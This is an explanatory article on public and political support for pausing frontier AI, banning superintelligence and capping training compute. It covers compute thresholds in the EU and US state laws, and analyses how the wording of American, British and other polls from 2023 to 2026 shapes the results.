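# Political support for pausing frontier AI and capping training compute

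## What supporters ask for and what counts as support

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and many of those companies' own employees have argued for limits on how fast or how far it goes. Some fear that models will help people mount cyberattacks or build weapons. Others fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, and doubt that anyone could control it. There is broad public sympathy for limits, but governments have not made them policy.

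Supporters ask for at least four different things, and many people want one of them and reject another. Journalists and campaigners tend to describe support for any of them as "support for a pause".

### Slowdown, pause, prohibition and cap

A slowdown means that development continues at a deliberately reduced speed, which people inside the companies call "pacing". In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Because the request is conditional, someone can sign the statement and still think today's speed is fine. An executive can also want every company to slow down together but refuse to stop alone, for fear of falling behind.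 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes roughly this position to the industry's leaders.

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to developing AI above some level, lasting until a set date or until a condition is met. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for one in an open letter in March 2023. A person can support a pause and still oppose any ban on superintelligence, for example if they want superintelligence built eventually but think safety researchers need time first.

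A prohibition bars developers from building a whole class of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, to be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The organisers acknowledge that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and a signatory can welcome next year's models and oppose a pause on them.

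The line between a pause and a prohibition is blurry, since both can end when a condition is met. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called the Statement a "superintelligence moratorium" in its newsletter, although the signatories had asked for a "prohibition". In practice, the two differ mostly in that a pause with an end date lapses unless somebody renews it, while a prohibition stays until somebody shows that the conditions for lifting it are met.

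A compute cap limits the computation that any developer may use to train a model. A regulator can set this limit as a number before training starts, whereas people still disagree about what would count as superintelligence. Someone may therefore favour a cap and consider a prohibition on superintelligence too vague to enforce. A supporter of prohibition could just as reasonably consider a fixed cap inadequate, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, and superintelligence could one day be trained within the limit.

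### Training compute

During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations all this takes. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them roughly one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP per *second* is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

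For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from simple counting, which Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that tracks computing trends, sets out. When the model processes a token (the forward pass), each parameter costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again, so four more.

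Take a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A developer can also get this figure by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of peak. At 40 per cent, 100,000 of these chips would finish the example run in about 35 days.

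Many large models are "mixture-of-experts" models rather than dense ones. They use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If our trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters per token, the total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Someone also has to decide which computation counts. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, told developers to include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Failed experiments do not count, and neither does the training of a larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one. The parent-model exclusion seems to leave a gap, because a small model can inherit much of a huge model's ability while almost none of the huge model's compute is counted.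 The Commission also accepts estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error. For the dense example, that margin runs from about 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, so an acceptable estimate could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold that American lawmakers have used.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, though training above it remains lawful. Lawmakers have adopted several thresholds, but none of those described below is a cap.

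| Measure | Threshold | Duties above it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force; Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents; larger firms also publish a risk framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
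| New York, RAISE Act | Same models as California | Disclosures, risk documents, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Report training activity and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked 20 January 2025 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than its compute implies. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties no longer apply if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

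*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as archived in AGORA, counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run towards a model's total training compute. Its heaviest duties, which are to publish, assess and report, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that meets those duties may train a model of any size.

New York's law originally defined a covered model by a test of 10^26 operations plus more than $100 million in compute costs. Lawmakers then replaced this test with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

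Both state laws face federal pressure. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). He had already revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 AI order on the first day of his new term (law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025).

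Many developers have trained models above these thresholds, which is clear evidence that the thresholds are not ceilings. By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP in its data, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, to February 2025, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. California enacted SB 53 seven months after Grok-3. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the EU threshold. Many of these numbers are inferred because developers often publish too little to calculate them directly.

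Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows tenfold in roughly 17 months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. An outdated threshold mostly means that more companies file paperwork, but a cap of 10^26 FLOP set today would force the leading developers to train models smaller than some they have already released.

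### Forms of support

How much a person or government commits to a measure is separate from how strict the measure is. For example, a survey respondent can favour a permanent ban without committing to anything, while a legislature can pass a binding law that only requires disclosure.

Survey answers are the weakest form of support. They show which way people lean on a question as worded, but they do not by themselves show how much the issue matters to voters compared with rent or health care (its salience). The wording can also combine quite different views. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, polling released with the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 found that about two in three US adults thought superintelligence should not be created, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure covers both people who never want it built and people who would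 accept it after such proof. Holding either view is not the same as asking for a pause on current models.

Signing a statement takes a little more commitment, because it ties a name to a text. A signature is good evidence that the person supports that text but poor evidence of what everyone else thinks, because people who choose to sign are not a representative sample of the public. The Statement's organisers display a total of 71,390 signatures without a date, and that total includes 5,000 from a parallel petition. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the Statement lacked any detail on how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details. Alexander's defence seems fair, but it implies that signatories have agreed on a goal and on very little of the means.

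Employees' signatures should also be counted separately from their employers' endorsements. "Pacing the Frontier" has both. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi counted 1,224 staff signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text as companies.

Legislators who sponsor a bill take responsibility for a specific text, with definitions and penalties that someone has to write and defend. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did this in September 2026 with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sponsorship is weak evidence that a majority would vote for a bill, since most bills in the US Congress never become law.

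A government statement carries the authority of the state, though it does not bind developers and a later government can drop it. Individual legislators cannot issue one. In September 2026, a letter on a member's page of the New York State Assembly (2026) website urged AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. This appeal for a slowdown came from the people behind the letter, not from the state. New York has adopted the RAISE Act, but the act does not slow developers down.

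Only a law or treaty can bind a developer that disagrees. A reader still has to check what the law or treaty requires and how long it is likely to last. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months. A treaty would also need a way for each country to verify that the others comply.

Lawsuits don't fit on this scale. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI companies and asked the court for a freeze on frontier development, which no legislature has given them (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*). The filing shows how far those four organisations will go but doesn't measure how many people agree with them.

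### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a training pause.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on extinction risk from AI.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 2 August 2025: EU duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
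- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the original RAISE Act.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act.
- 28 July 2026: AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models.
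- September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- 3 November 2026: The United States holds midterm elections.
- 12 November 2026: News breaks of the nonprofits' lawsuit against five AI companies.

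## American polls on slowing, pausing and banning advanced AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and several polls have found majorities for a pause. Support depends heavily on which other answers the pollster offers. In September 2026, support for stopping or pausing advanced AI ranged from 30 per cent in one national poll to 68 per cent in another.

### Five polls from September 2026

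AI executives had called for a slowdown earlier that month, and Sanders and Casar had announced their bill, so there was a lot of news about AI risk when people answered these polls.

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) says the respondents came from a probability-based panel, whose members the institute picks at random, whereas anyone can join the opt-in panels that many online pollsters use. The question was only about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full breakdown of answers.

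Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Respondents chose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do.

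The 68 per cent figure comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the result but paraphrased the question and named no outside sponsor.

| Pollster | Choice | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Express Tribune |
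| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| AP-NORC | Pace is too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Quinnipiac | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |

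Quinnipiac's question is the most informative of the four because it separated slowing from stopping. Some 77 per cent chose one or the other, and most of them wanted companies to slow down. Public First didn't offer a slowdown, and 48 per cent chose the pause, though some of them would presumably have settled for slowing down. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the fifth poll, by CBS News, similarly reported as its headline finding that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac and Public First results aren't fully comparable, because Quinnipiac's "stop" lasted until someone could evaluate safety, while Public First's pause rested on the idea that AI is already good enough.

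The Data for Progress result is harder to use because the question combined a pause with a permanent ban. A voter who liked the pause but not the ban had to decide which mattered more, so the 68 per cent doesn't measure support for either policy alone. The description may also have been narrower than the bill's. Common Dreams described programs that surpass human cognition, whereas Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also covers AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

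AP-NORC's 64 per cent expressed a view about the speed of AI development, which a person can hold without wanting the government to act. Quinnipiac came closer to policy when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 86 per cent in favour and 9 per cent against. It is usually good practice to mention a policy's drawback in the question, but the drawback here was a slowdown, which most respondents wanted anyway.

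### The pause polls of 2025

The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute released the polling with its Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI development until safety is proven. Separately, 64 per cent (the "two in three" figure) opposed creating superintelligence, which the survey called "superhuman AI", without proof of safety. That total combines the 30 per cent who never want it built with the roughly 34 per cent who would accept it on conditions.

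Respondents could support several approaches at once, and many did. Nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development. That share and the share backing an immediate pause add up to well over 100 per cent, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both, although a developer can't do both at the same time. "Support" in this survey therefore means something like finding an approach acceptable, not preferring it to the others.

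Verasight, a polling company, had asked a similar question two months earlier in a survey it funded itself. It told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports 67 per cent in favour, more than half of them strongly, with 16 per cent against and 17 per cent unsure.

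Support was about the same in the Verasight and Bryson Gillette polls, although Verasight's condition for ending the pause is much weaker. Congress could end Verasight's pause by passing a law, while Bryson Gillette's requires proof of safety, which might take decades or never arrive. Two polls alone are not enough to establish why support was similar, but the similarity suggests that many respondents react to the idea of a pause that comes with some reassurance and don't weigh how long it would last.

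The two surveys closely match, even though the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition and Verasight has no stake in one, so campaigners did not simply manufacture the majority for a pause. However, both pollsters asked about a pause without offering a milder policy as an alternative.

### What happens when a milder option is available

The best evidence on this comes from the AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI risk but has its own view on the subject and a sister advocacy group. Its results usually support regulation. For example, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* found that 81 per cent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails, against 6 per cent who preferred no regulation. But the institute's June 2026 survey also produced the least encouraging result for supporters of a ban.

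The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, conducted on 10–11 June, that used a series of forced choices. One option was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. The institute interprets the first result more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition, which seems right.

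In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, while 21 per cent chose a ban on AI more powerful than today's. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and an opponent the second. The two items differ in substance, since AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. The larger difference is that respondents could agree with the first statement without giving anything up, but to choose the ban they had to reject standards that promised to prevent bioweapons and loss of control. Supporters of a pause dispute whether standards could do this.

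A parallel question on local data centres shows the effect more clearly because the wording of the ban did not change. Support for a ban was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when the alternative included guardrails. Support for federal oversight was steadier, ranging from 59 to 78 per cent across eight framings and always beating the alternative by a wide margin.

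Together, the 21 per cent and Quinnipiac's 30 per cent suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans prefer stopping to a milder course. Majorities support a pause, but they include many people who would be content with less.

Older polls show similar effects. AI Impacts, a research group that collected early surveys, lists a Public First poll that offered keeping the current pace as an option. Of its respondents, 39 per cent chose that, 33 per cent wanted to slow down and 11 per cent wanted to accelerate. In January 2024, Verasight gave respondents a prosperity argument for speeding up and a safety argument for slowing down. Its *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports 47 per cent for slowing, 24 per cent for speeding up and 29 per cent for neither. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, 77 per cent wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and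 get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). The higher figure is unsurprising, because that wording pairs going slowly with getting AI right, which few people would oppose.

Support persists, however, when polls include counterarguments or use neutral wording. When researchers in 2023 described the Future of Life Institute's open letter more neutrally than YouGov had, support for the pause it proposed fell slightly but still considerably exceeded opposition.

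### China and American leadership

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he says it would give China an advantage. Fox News put a version of that argument to 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. So naming China does not by itself produce a majority for rapid advancement. The headline overstates the result, though, because a "careful approach" need not be slow and the poll did not offer a pause as an option.

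In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 50 per cent of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, while 23 per cent wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible. The larger group supported restraining every country, including China, rather than having the United States stop alone.

Americans are lukewarm about leading the world in AI. In Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, published as *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent called it extremely or very important that the US be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. Only 12 per cent said the US is more advanced than China, while 36 per cent said China is more advanced and a third weren't sure. This fits with AP-NORC's September poll. Ortutay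 and Sanders reported that about 8 in 10 adults in that poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. But the oldest voters were also the most worried about AI in the AI Policy Institute's survey, with 73 per cent more concerned than excited, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. Fox, whose question mentioned China, found voters over 65 more willing than younger ones to forge ahead with AI. Older voters may therefore be the most responsive to warnings about both AI and China.

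None of these questions asked what Americans would want if the US paused and China did not, which is the case that Trump raises.

### Treaties and compute caps

There is little evidence on support for pausing frontier AI or capping training compute. The AI Policy Institute's June report breaks down fifteen items by party, from off switches to export controls, but none is a compute cap. Few voters are likely to know what training compute is, so their answers about a cap would depend heavily on how the pollster explained it.

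The same survey found that 55 per cent of respondents favoured coordinating with allies on standards and 26 per cent opposed it. Most domestic safety measures received more support, and agreeing standards with allies is much easier than agreeing a binding limit with China.

University of Maryland researchers polled people on a treaty covering lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human choosing the target. They showed people arguments for both sides, including the argument that limits on the US and its allies could help enemies who ignored them. Majorities of 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, but 74 per cent still favoured working towards a ban with an international agency to enforce it. This gives some reason to think that an AI treaty could keep majority support in a poll that raised the same objection. It is weak evidence of support for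 limiting civilian AI, because people expect benefits from it, such as new medicines.

### Party differences and the trend since 2023

The parties differ more over how serious the danger is than over what to do about AI that nobody can control. The summary of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll on 18–21 September, shows one of the widest partisan gaps.

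| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks are "very serious" (September 2026) | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Pause, because AI is "good enough" (September 2026) | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | The Express Tribune |
| Pause plus permanent superintelligence ban (September 2026) | 72% | 63% | Common Dreams |
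| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control (June 2026) | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (June 2026) | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center |

Even the Republican figures are high for a proposal from Sanders, a democratic socialist. But the near-perfect agreement in June was on the statement that would require the least of anyone. A Republican voter who thinks controlling AI will be easy and a Democrat who thinks it may be impossible can both agree with it.

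The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast has probably grown since 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* puts it at 49 per cent in 2023, when 30 per cent were content with the pace, 2.5 per cent found it too slow and 19 per cent were uncertain. Pew Research Center offered respondents similar answer choices in February 2026. Its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 16 per cent were not sure.

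Some of that 14-point rise could come from the change of pollster. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57 per cent in March 2026, and an Economist/YouGov poll found 71 per cent in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These two polls, taken two months apart, differ by as much as the supposed trend. The wish for a slowdown was also not new, since the AIMS article cites an earlier AI Policy Institute poll in which 72 per cent preferred slowing AI down and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up.

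Questions that one pollster repeats are better evidence. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share was 55 per cent in March 2026 and 53 per cent that September, so most of the increase came before the warnings of autumn 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March release, also shows that the share who think the government does too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 per cent over the preceding year. In December 2025, Fox found that 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

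Not every measure moved that way. Gallup (2026) reports that 27 per cent of respondents trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 figures. In an earlier poll of registered voters, reported in The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, 62 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 56 per cent of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll.

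Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The issue has begun to look partisan, although majorities in both parties still think AI is moving too fast.

### Whether respondents understand the question

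Sceptics can object, with some justification, that most people have never thought about superintelligence and are just reacting to an alarming word. AI Impacts lists three surveys in which 6, 10 and 22 per cent of respondents agreed that AI was already smarter than humans, which suggests a fair amount of confusion or careless answering in polls of this kind.

Bryson Gillette tried to deal with the problem in two ways. First, it described superhuman AI to respondents, with examples, before asking about it, and had them rate possible benefits as well as risks. This makes the answers better informed but less like the opinions people hold before being polled. In the description, it told them that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some respondents.

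Second, the firm tested what respondents knew about current AI. About a quarter answered at least 12 of the 16 questions correctly, 61 per cent got between 8 and 11, and 15 per cent got 7 or fewer. The low scorers were the least afraid, which counts against the idea that ignorance drove the fear. Among high scorers, 79 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65 per cent of the middle group and 48 per cent of low scorers.

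The results on a pause give the sceptic more support. Of the three groups, only low scorers had an immediate pause among their three most popular approaches. High scorers' top choice was regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, though they may still have backed a pause in larger numbers, since these are only rankings. But 39 per cent of low scorers also supported unrestricted development, which seems inconsistent with supporting a pause. Some of them were probably agreeing with whatever they read.

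How much people say they know about AI is a less reliable guide to their views. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who knew hardly anything. In Bryson Gillette's poll, however, people who rated themselves advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development, with 46 per cent in favour.

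Respondents can also understand the question but have a different danger in mind. In September, Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry may well want AI to slow down, but a pause on training frontier models would do little for him if it left self-driving software alone.

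### How much the issue matters to voters

The polls are least encouraging for campaigners on how highly voters prioritise AI. The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, did not list AI among their top two issues despite thinking extinction likely.

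"Don't care" is a little harsh, because a voter can pick only two issues from such a list. Someone who cannot pay the rent may choose prices and health care and still be sincerely concerned about AI. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their lives, and that opinion could move quickly once they do. The fieldwork also preceded September's warnings and resignations, so the 6 per cent figure may be out of date. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue.

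Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to vote for. Labow reported that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither.

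## Polls in other countries

Outside the United States, the clearest evidence on support for a ban comes from Britain, where YouGov asked about one in 2023 and 2025. YouGov ran both polls for a campaign group that wants a ban. Most other foreign surveys cover whether AI makes people nervous or whether governments should regulate it, so they provide little evidence about support for a pause.

### British polls on a ban

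ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned both polls. YouGov ran the first on 18–19 October 2023. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports the results but not the sample size. The second poll surveyed 2,344 adults on 16–17 January 2025, and its results are in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025).

| Measure | Support, October 2023 | Support, January 2025 |
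|---|---|---|
| Ban smarter-than-human AI | 60% (by international treaty) | 60% (by prohibition) |
| Prevent superhuman AI from arriving quickly | 74% | 73% |
| Slow the growth of AI capabilities | 57% (24% opposed) | Not reported |
| Prohibit AI that can improve itself | Not reported | 63% |
| Oversee large-scale computing | 74% (register large training runs) | 76% (monitor large compute clusters) |

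Support for a ban was the same in both polls, but the wording changed too much for this to be good evidence of a trend. In each poll, the share who wanted to stop superhuman AI from arriving quickly was 13 or 14 percentage points higher than the share who wanted to ban it. Presumably some respondents would accept superhuman AI if it came slowly enough.

The 57 per cent for slowing the growth of AI capabilities is oddly low, since a similar idea, preventing a rapid jump to superhuman capabilities, had 17 points more support in the same poll. Some respondents may be happy for AI to improve quickly as long as it stays below human level. Others probably reacted to the word "superhuman".

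Neither poll reported a question on a compute cap. Registering training runs and monitoring computers are closer to the compute thresholds already in law.

The 60 per cent figure may also overstate support. In the American polls, support for a ban fell sharply when respondents could choose safety standards instead. The British respondents did not have to choose between a ban and milder measures, and 82 per cent of them also backed mandatory testing in 2025. According to ControlAI's summary, one question in that survey offered a choice between the "current unregulated approach" and a framework designed to prevent potential dangers, which is rather leading.

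In Britain in 2023, more than 70 per cent of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters each wanted to prevent superhuman AI from arriving quickly. A treaty banning smarter-than-human AI had the support of 69 per cent of people who had voted to leave the EU and 60 per cent of those who had voted to remain, so a general dislike of international bodies did not extend to this treaty. In 2025 only 9 per cent of Britons trusted technology executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation (Perrigo, 2025, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*).

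### British evidence against a pause

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of British and American adults by Public First, a polling firm that was not promoting a ban. The results are less encouraging for campaigners. Only 21 per cent of UK adults thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, and 40 per cent had not known that leading AI companies were trying. But a ban on new AI research was the only policy tested that more people called a bad idea than a good one.

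That ban would have been much broader than a prohibition on superintelligence, since it would presumably have stopped medical AI research too. Someone could easily reject it and support ControlAI's version. Still, the result suggests that Britons are not ready to stop all AI research.

Public First also asked about foreign competition, which ControlAI's published results leave out. Respondents chose between keeping Britain at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead. They favoured responsible development by only 43 to 39 per cent, far short of the large majorities for caution on other questions. This question comes about as close as any in these polls to President Trump's objection to a slowdown, but it is still milder than the real dilemma because "responsible development" need not involve a pause.

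Some researchers go further and say the British public is not asking for AI to be stopped or slowed. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a study of public attitudes made with the Australian philanthropy Minderoo Foundation, concludes that the public "isn't asking anyone to stop". In Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*, Professor Elena Simperl of King's College London says the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI".

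The evidence for these claims is thin. In December 2025, YouGov asked 2,911 UK adults, on behalf of Diffusion, about six policy trade-offs, on independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright, child safety, digital ID and health data. None of the six was a pause, so respondents could not ask for one. Simperl was commenting on a survey about AI's economic effects. Her version of the claim is also hard to reconcile with the 57 per cent who supported slowing AI in 2023, and with the December survey. *UK Compass*, the full report of that survey, found that 65 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 2 per cent too slowly.

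### Regulation "even if" it slows AI down

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between regulating AI and developing it quickly. English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) report a YouGov study of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, conducted mostly in late 2025. Respondents chose between effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", and letting companies develop AI freely with less regulation. The study also asked how positive or negative they felt about AI.

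| Country | Regulate, even if slower | Develop freely | General feeling about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | Mostly negative |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | Slightly negative |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | Positive (37% to 20%) |
| United States | 71% | 14% | Mostly negative |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | Evenly split |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | Positive (27% to 18%) |

Majorities in every country surveyed, including France, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands, supported regulation. But the question mentioned a slowdown only as a possible side effect, so the results don't distinguish respondents who want companies to test their models, and hope this delays them by a few weeks, from those who want companies to stop for a decade.

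Canadians answered a similar question in much the same way. Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) reports a self-funded online survey of 1,803 adults on 7–11 May 2026. In it, 68 per cent supported heavy regulation "even if it slows development", while 16 per cent would leave technology companies to regulate themselves. Support for regulation was 84 per cent among Liberal voters and 52 per cent among Conservative voters. In August 2025, the pollster Leger asked 1,518 Canadians whether governments should regulate AI to ensure ethical and safe use, and 85 per cent agreed, according to North Shore News. That question did not mention any drawbacks of regulation.

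The Angus Reid Institute also found 68 per cent opposed to a large AI data centre within a few blocks of their home. This doesn't show support for a compute cap, because many of the objectors would probably accept the same computers somewhere else. Two-thirds thought such centres were bad for energy and the environment, but 46 per cent said Canada needs its own AI infrastructure, and only 25 per cent dismissed that concern.

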